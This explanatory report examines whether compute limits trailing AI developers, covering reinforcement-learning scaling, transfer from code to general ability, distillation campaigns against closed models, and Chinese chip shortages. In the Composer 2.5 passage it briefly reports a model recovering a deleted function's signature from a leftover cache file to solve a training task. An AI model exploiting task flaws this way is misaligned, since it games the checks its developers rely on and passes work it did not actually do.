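In early 2025, it seemed that anyone with a strong open base model could add reasoning through post-training for very little money. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. That was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). It equals 46 chips running for three months, although a model of R1-Zero's size would not fit on 46 chips during training, so in practice the work takes more chips for less time. Tuning DeepSeek-V3 on R1's reasoning reportedly cost even less, at $10,000.

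Developers have since used far more compute on this stage. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In Composer 2, post-training and continued pretraining together took three quarters of the total compute. The low-compute methods of early 2025 still work, but developers who want to stay near the frontier evidently don't think they are enough.

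Khatri and colleagues also ran the largest open study of what this compute buys, using more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They found that the share of new problems the model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve in the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves before this training, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using C_mid gives half of the gain, ten times as much compute gives 91%, and a hundred times as much gives 99%. A developer with only a tenth of another's compute for reinforcement learning may therefore lose nearly half of the gain or almost none of it, depending on where they are on the curve.

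The ceiling, A, depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and followers can copy that improvement at no cost once it is published. Some methods that did better in small runs had lower ceilings and did worse in large ones. Khatri and colleagues could usually predict these reversals, which makes them less of a problem for developers who can only afford small runs. In one run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000.

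The base model mattered more than the training recipe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Someone who downloads a large base model gets that advantage without paying for the pretraining. Cursor found something similar when it gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned to predict code better also earned more reward afterwards. Pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to complement each other here, and open weights supply the pretraining, which is harder for a small developer to do.

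The curve applies to one model and one set of problems, so A is not a limit on what reinforcement learning can do in general. A developer can raise A by finding harder tasks. Cursor did so for Composer 2.5, which trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Such tasks need careful design, because in one of them the model worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered the deleted function's signature from it.

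These curves may also not hold outside mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests predictions from small runs on runs with 10 or 100 times as much compute, and argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. Performance on tasks relevant to dangerous general ability, such as running a long project or persuading people, may therefore not follow the curves seen in mathematics.

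A more basic question is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. If it only makes old abilities more reliable, the pretrained base model sets the limit, and a rule that keeps strong base models closed would be very effective. One way to test this is to compare how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in a thousand attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than its base on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which means that training had narrowed what the model could do on those tests.

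There were exceptions where the base was very weak. On BoxNet, a planning task, the trained Qwen model went from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the models' answers. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the base. (The base might have used it in the 17th.)

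Cursor got a more favourable result with much more compute. Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. Cursor interprets this as a sign that training widened the range of problems the model could solve as well as making it more consistent. The two results don't really conflict, since Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, while Cursor did a very large run after extra pretraining on code. But it is still unclear how much training a developer needs to get past the base model's limits.

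### From code or mathematics to general ability

The leakage objection is strongest for coding models, and it depends on the assumption that coding ability helps with other tasks. Most experiments on this involve mathematics, and their results are mixed.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. The gains carried over to other kinds of task in only some of them. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than models trained to imitate worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was unreliable even with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but not at every other task.

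Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model, in which an AI model picks a strategy and then carries it out. After training on mathematics, the AI model chooses only among the strategies that the training favoured, even on a new task, and their relative probabilities stay the same. In an invented example, an AI model facing a planning task would initially use strategies P, Q and R with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only R works. If the mathematics training favours Q and R, the chance of choosing R doubles to 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 40%. If it favours P and Q, the chance falls to zero. The same training can therefore help or ruin performance on other tasks, depending on which strategies they need and how likely the base model was to use each one.

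Other experiments found little effect in either direction. In *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), training a Qwen model on its own answers to mathematics problems moved its average on five general tests from 34.9 to 35.0. A different Qwen model, trained on science, logic and common-sense questions, did improve at answering multi-step questions about long documents, from 11.7 to 14.4. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek trained a model on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The model solved 21.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when it started with code, 19.1% when it started with general text, and 20.5% with no first stage, so the benefit of code was small.

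These experiments don't show what someone could build from a model that had always been narrow. Qwen and Gemma had learned from a great deal of general text before their extra training in mathematics. If such a model fails to improve at planning, the failure isn't evidence that a purely mathematical model would be useless to someone building a planner. If it improves, its general pretraining may have made the transfer possible.

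A useful experiment would compare two models with the same training compute, one pretrained on code alone and one on general data. Researchers would give both the same reinforcement learning as agents, then test them on work unrelated to programming. Without such a result, critics of open coding models are assuming that training on code gives a model a lot of general ability, and defenders are assuming that it gives little. I suspect it gives a fair amount, because public code comes with comments, manuals and arguments about bugs, so a model trained on "code alone" would also learn a lot of ordinary English.

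A company that wants a narrow model often starts with a general one. Cursor calls Composer 2 a domain-specialised model, but it is built on Kimi K2.5 and all of that model's general pretraining. A rule that sorted models by purpose might well allow Cursor to publish the weights, and anyone could then train Composer 2 on other kinds of work.

A model can also gain general ability from a teacher model while training on a narrow set of questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and training moves it towards what the teacher would have written. Students trained only on programming or science questions generally got better at mathematics too, because the teacher was good at mathematics. The choice of teacher had a larger effect than the subject of the questions. A regulator who looked only at a model's training questions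 would miss this, so a rule for narrow models would need to take into account the base and teacher models they descend from.

### Methods that pay off mainly in large runs

Someone who can't download a suitable base model has to train one, so it matters whether published methods work at a small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training many small models with and without particular improvements. Their main comparison, which Epoch AI describes in detail, is between a modern transformer and the LSTM, the design transformers replaced.

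| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a modern transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 times as much |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 times as much |
| 10^23 (extrapolated) | over 20,000 times as much |

Almost all of the gain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Both changes matter more as runs get bigger. The other improvements helped only a little, and by about the same factor at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, summarises the figures as a rough doubling of efficiency from a design that uses only part of the model for each token, and less than a 1.5-fold gain from five other well-known changes combined.

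The last row of the table deserves little confidence because it extends the trend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 FLOP (10^17 for LSTMs). The study also leaves out better data and post-training, which can help small developers a great deal, as the small open project nanochat suggests. Nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). If that is roughly right, better data reduced the cost of training this small model more than better algorithms did.

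Davidson, writing in November 2026, asks how much scale dependence matters for a company that keeps improving its methods while its compute stays fixed. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. If the company had used the new methods with the old budget of 10^25, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain at constant compute would be 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that scale dependence probably slows such a company only a little, because companies compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Davidson also asks companies to publish the measurements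 that would settle the question.

This is reassuring for a leader whose compute stops growing, but not for a newcomer with a thousandth of that compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A newcomer at the smaller scale would gain almost nothing even from copying the method perfectly, which supports the reply from compute.

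Scale dependence also makes open weights more valuable. Kimi K2.5 already includes whatever gains its methods produced at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who downloads it gets those gains, even if they could never do a training run large enough to benefit from the methods themselves. If scale dependence is strong, published weights therefore help small developers much more than published papers do. A rule that restricted the weights of general models but not research would then work better than the ordinary estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, at least until such weights became available some other way.

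### What it takes to invent a method

A newcomer that can't copy a method may try to invent one, which requires chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original publication. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty.

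The amounts are tiny compared with a modern training run. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 145,000 times as much compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they compute the same result faster. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed a negligible number of operations but hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

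Barnett then found that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would capping its hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless something else, such as a law, also restricts research. The limits might have more effect later, because the compute used to develop innovations that need real training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues until 2028, the median project will need about 10^24 FLOP.

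Barnett's estimates probably understate how much compute research takes. They count what researchers published and leave out failures, and for most innovations they also leave out later tests of whether the method works in a large model. If the most valuable methods are those whose benefits appear at scale, those tests take the most compute. The transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, but nobody could have learned from experiments on eight chips that its advantage over LSTMs would grow to a factor of thousands. Epoch's finding about research budgets also suggests that research takes more compute than Barnett estimates. Companies that use most of their research compute outside the final training run presumably have reasons to, although synthetic data may account for much of that use.

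The catalogue also stops at pretraining. Barnett suggests that post-training methods might need less compute to develop, because developers have used little compute for that stage in the past, but he warns that this may change. The study by Khatri and colleagues, which used 400,000 chip-hours, is a sign that it already has. Assuming a generous 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, the study used about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the true figure is several times lower, it is still thousands of times the compute the transformer took. Khatri and colleagues complain that progress in reinforcement learning now depends on experiments too large for most academic researchers.

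But the study produced its recipe by testing and combining existing methods, and the recipe is published. A developer with 50 chips could not have done the study but can follow the recipe. The compute needed for research therefore holds back a newcomer only in areas where nobody who has that compute is willing to publish. A rule about model weights would not change who publishes papers.

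## Reports of trailing developers training on closed models' outputs

A rule that requires general models to stay closed stops people from downloading the weights. But if the developer still sells access, customers can train their own models on its model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese developers have done this on a very large scale. If so, the followers' apparent efficiency comes partly from compute that the leaders paid for.

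### How answers stand in for compute

If a model solves some kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning has to generate about 1,000 attempts to get one success for the model to learn from. A stronger model's worked solution supplies that success immediately, because its developer has already done the search. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. He calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. A company with money but too few chips can in effect rent them by paying for answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips.

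Strictly, distillation means training a model to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outside customers don't get those probabilities, so they train on the text alone, and they may not need much of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models at about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that much data takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a two-hundredth of the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero.

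The students were versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already pretrained. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

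The largest student came close to its teacher, but the smallest solved little more than a third as many AIME problems as the teacher. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Someone who wants one narrow ability can therefore save much more compute than someone who wants a good general model. This is a problem for the argument that compute is still a limit, because some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are fairly narrow.

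Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled from the full-sized ones, often do worse on tasks that require remembering a lot. (Even so, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.)

A model's most valuable output to copy is the reasoning it writes before it answers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Measuring how much either student gained from Claude overall would also require its score before distillation.

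Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds, without giving figures, that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. If this is right, filtering dangerous topics out of a model's answers won't fully prevent dangerous abilities from spreading.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often works best.

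### The reported campaigns

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On February 12, 2026, it sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

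Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported the number of exchanges, each made up of one request and Claude's answer to it. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported in February | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe wording |
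| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reported in February | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported in February | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days, March–April | Coding sessions and data for later training |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | Reasoning |
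| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July | Reasoning, training tasks |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |

In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime, and MiniMax for a second time, without giving volumes for either.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. But if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of its training. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

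These totals probably overstate how much text went into training. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept at least some of them for training. Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and to research model designs. All of this saves a trailing developer chips or staff time, but much of it isn't distillation.

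Few of the named companies have replied in detail. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and argued that distillation is common in both countries, in a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

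The US government has largely taken the companies' side. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such campaigns, list those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026) reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot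 as well, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own records, but Chinese documents provide separate evidence that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. This makes it hard to deny that Chinese developers distil American models, though how much they gain from it is a separate question.

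### How much of the lag it explains

CyberScoop reports that the NSA, FBI and CISA called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. Anthropic said in February that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Neither statement includes a measurement, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

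Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise distillation. It competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. When a Chinese company builds a strong model with few chips, people take this as evidence that the controls have failed, and Anthropic replies that the company copied much of the model's ability.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the opposite case. It argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start on new kinds of problem, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek had shown with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples. According to the essay, the hard part is building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, and a developer has to do that itself. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars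 for worked solutions, and Chinese companies could hire their own experts.

Lambert mostly agrees, and expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. These critics also have a stake in the question, since Zyphra distils other companies' models and Lambert builds open ones. The Zyphra essay concedes that distillation is "vastly cheaper" than using human experts, and that one way of training without a teacher model wastes some compute. So even by the essay's account, distillation saves followers money and chips, though they could manage without it.

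Epoch's essay comes closest to calculating how much compute distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch tentatively concludes from the models distilled from R1, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, and distillation was only part of the reason.

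We can turn such a saving into months with the earlier formula for a developer that has a tenth of the leader's compute, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. If distillation saves a factor of s, the remaining gap is 10/s, so:

lag in years = ln(10/s) / ln(g)

| Compute saved by distillation | Lag if g is 24 | Lag if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 months | 15.4 months |
| Threefold | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
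| Fivefold | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |

With g at 24, a threefold saving shortens the lag to about the four months Epoch measured on its index. This match doesn't show that distillation is responsible, because a compute gap well below tenfold would shorten the lag just as much, and Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with a gap that small.

Distillation may also partly explain why open models trail further on private tests than on public ones. Epoch warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. The White House similarly said in its April memorandum that these models appear comparable "on select benchmarks" but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until recently but no longer always is, and offers the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

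### When the best teacher is missing

If trailing developers depended heavily on the outputs of the strongest closed models, they should struggle to surpass the models they can use, and struggle more when a company doesn't release its best model.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that six days after K3's launch in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot replied that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, which it said was too little time to train such a model, according to ignacyr's *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (2026).

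The timing rules out using Fable's answers in most of K3's training, but not in a late stage of post-training. The models distilled from R1 needed only 4 billion tokens, and Anthropic says that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Still, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign is about Claude Opus models, so it doesn't support Kratsios's claim about Fable. K3 reportedly calls itself Claude about 15% of the time, so it may well have learned from some version of Claude.

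If K3's teachers were mostly older models, it seems to have passed them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the counts are generous to K3. K3 may still have needed its teachers, because a developer can reach a teacher's level by copying it and then go further with its own reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. A teacher's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit its student's, but it may still affect how quickly a trailing developer advances.

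Mythos Preview may be weaker evidence than it first appears that trailing developers depend on closed models' outputs. Anthropic never offered it to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil it, and no open model had matched its cyber score by October. But no open model had quite matched GPT-5.5 either, which also came out in April and was available to outsiders. Both models may simply have been hard to match, whether or not other developers could train on their outputs.

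Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on cyber tasks. Anthropic says its safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Z.ai turned to another American company's top model. GLM-5.3 still became the best open model on the cyber index. This suggests a company gains little by guarding an ability if a rival sells something similar.

A better test may be under way. In October Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the data available to distillers by around 90 to 99%. If Claude's outputs were an important source of training data, models whose developers gathered their data after that should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November, but Moonshot could have collected most of the data it needed before the new defences. Models released in 2027 will be more informative, though their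 developers may still be able to use outputs from other companies' models instead.

### If the leaders slowed down or closed access

Lifland and colleagues propose that the US government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. They expect Chinese developers to slow down if American ones do. The table above gives a rough idea of how much followers would lose without distillation. If distillation saves them a factor of three in compute, losing it would put a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute about four months further behind with g at 24, or seven months with g at 6. Slower progress at the frontier would probably also lower g, lengthening the lag further.

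Trailing developers that can't train on a closed model's outputs also need a larger training run. A developer that needed 1,000 H100s with distillation would need about 3,000 for the same length of time without it. Inspectors could find the larger cluster more easily, which would somewhat strengthen the argument that compute still limits who can build dangerous general AI.

If the critics are right that trailing developers could do nearly as well without closed models' outputs, cutting off access to those outputs would gain little time. The developers' short lag would then come from their own efficiency, or from having more compute than outsiders think. Efficiency would do more to weaken the argument that compute still limits who can build dangerous AI, because efficient developers could reach a dangerous capability with a smaller training run whatever the leaders did.

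Even if no new closed models appeared, followers would still have the existing open models. Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones because developers can modify them. A newcomer could therefore still use Kimi K3 as a teacher model and save much of the compute needed to reach roughly its level. To get beyond that level, it would have to rely more on its own training.

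Tiered openness would do less than a halt if it only stopped companies from publishing weights, because they could still sell access to ever stronger general models. Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to prevent entirely while companies sell this access, and that no leading company will risk giving up those sales. Anthropic's defences suggest that a seller can at least reduce distillation a great deal, though it loses revenue by doing so. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that it wants other companies to adopt similar defences because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model.

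## Chip shortages: developers' accounts and the effect of export controls

Distillation lets a developer that can't get enough chips pay for another model's answers to train on. Chinese model developers say they are severely short of chips. For four years, the US government has also restricted which chips they can buy, so China is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government withholds compute from developers who are trying to catch up.

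### What Chinese developers say they lack

At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that US compute may be 10 to 100 times China's. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin also says that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers takes up the vast majority of Qwen's. Lin adds that rich companies seem to waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless, whereas poor ones have to design their algorithms and computer systems together.

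Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, told the same audience that China's gap with the US might be widening, because American companies keep most of their models closed. Researchers at the summit saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

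People who visited the companies in 2026 also reported shortages. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, about a ten-day trip that included Moonshot's headquarters, concludes that a lack of compute is holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. If ten Chinese companies shared that compute equally, each would have a tenth of OpenAI's, which is the lower end of Lin's range. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert reports that every developer wanted more Nvidia chips for training and was making slower progress without them. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models, but not for training them.

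These speakers have reasons to emphasise the shortage, since it makes their results look more impressive and supports the case for lifting export controls. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese contacts at a Shanghai conference in July most often asked for the US to take companies off its restriction lists. Some argued that a US government serious about safety would allow them more chips, because developers short of compute test less thoroughly. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by someone who travelled with Lambert, warns that the people they met were trying hard to make a good impression.

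Chip sellers have the opposite incentive. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us" in AI computing and has personally lobbied President Trump for permission to sell there.

Job advertisements are more trustworthy in this respect, because a company that misdescribes the work will attract the wrong applicants. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models using Nvidia's software, and for another job it preferred people who knew Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. Z.ai boasted that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller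 than the company's largest.

Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. The advertisements are good evidence of which chips the companies prefer, but they don't include quantities, so they can't show how many chips the companies are missing.

The most detailed developer's account of chip shortages comes from a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a group of investors, but it may not be genuine. A transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) is based on minutes of the meeting, which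 neither Liang nor the company had confirmed. In them, Liang attributes every difference from the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of that hardware had arrived in the previous two months.

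Liang was raising money when he made this claim, and it would appeal to investors to hear both that DeepSeek is unusually efficient and that more chips would close the gap. Still, the technical claims hold up fairly well. Liang reportedly treated 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds that this four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data through its memory. Training depends more on raw arithmetic, and Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's for that work.

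### Customers, experiments and final runs

A company can run short of chips for serving customers, for experiments or for its final training run. Chinese chips help most with serving customers. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips that runs its models. Z.ai says their value for money in coding is close to that of mainstream imported chips. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle its current customer traffic and much of its post-training, because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. But customers can quickly use up the capacity this frees. Traffic on Z.ai's platform grew more than 40-fold between the start of 2026 and the announcement.

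DeepSeek's chip shortage looks less severe for the final training run. If its 20,000 chips are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their rated speed, they can do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. That is around 14 times the estimated compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, and more than half of 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. The H-series also includes slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, so the real figure may be much lower.

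There is some evidence that Chinese chips alone are enough for a large final training run. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP and 33 days, and finds Meituan's account feasible but impossible to verify. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's best 2026 chips, compared with about five days on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s.

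Epoch AI (2026) reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not help it complete a training run.

The shortage probably harms experiments most. A developer can tolerate a final run that takes seven weeks instead of one, but if every experiment is that much slower, it learns less over the year. Cunningham suggests that the final run may use a fifth or less of a model programme's total compute. Lin told the Beijing summit that the Qwen team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion. Tests on small models are a poor way to discover methods whose benefits appear mainly in large runs.

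Liang seems to disagree. In the part of the transcript that Momentum Works (2026) translated, Liang says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. Both views could be right, because having an idea takes far fewer chips than testing whether it still works in a model with a trillion parameters.

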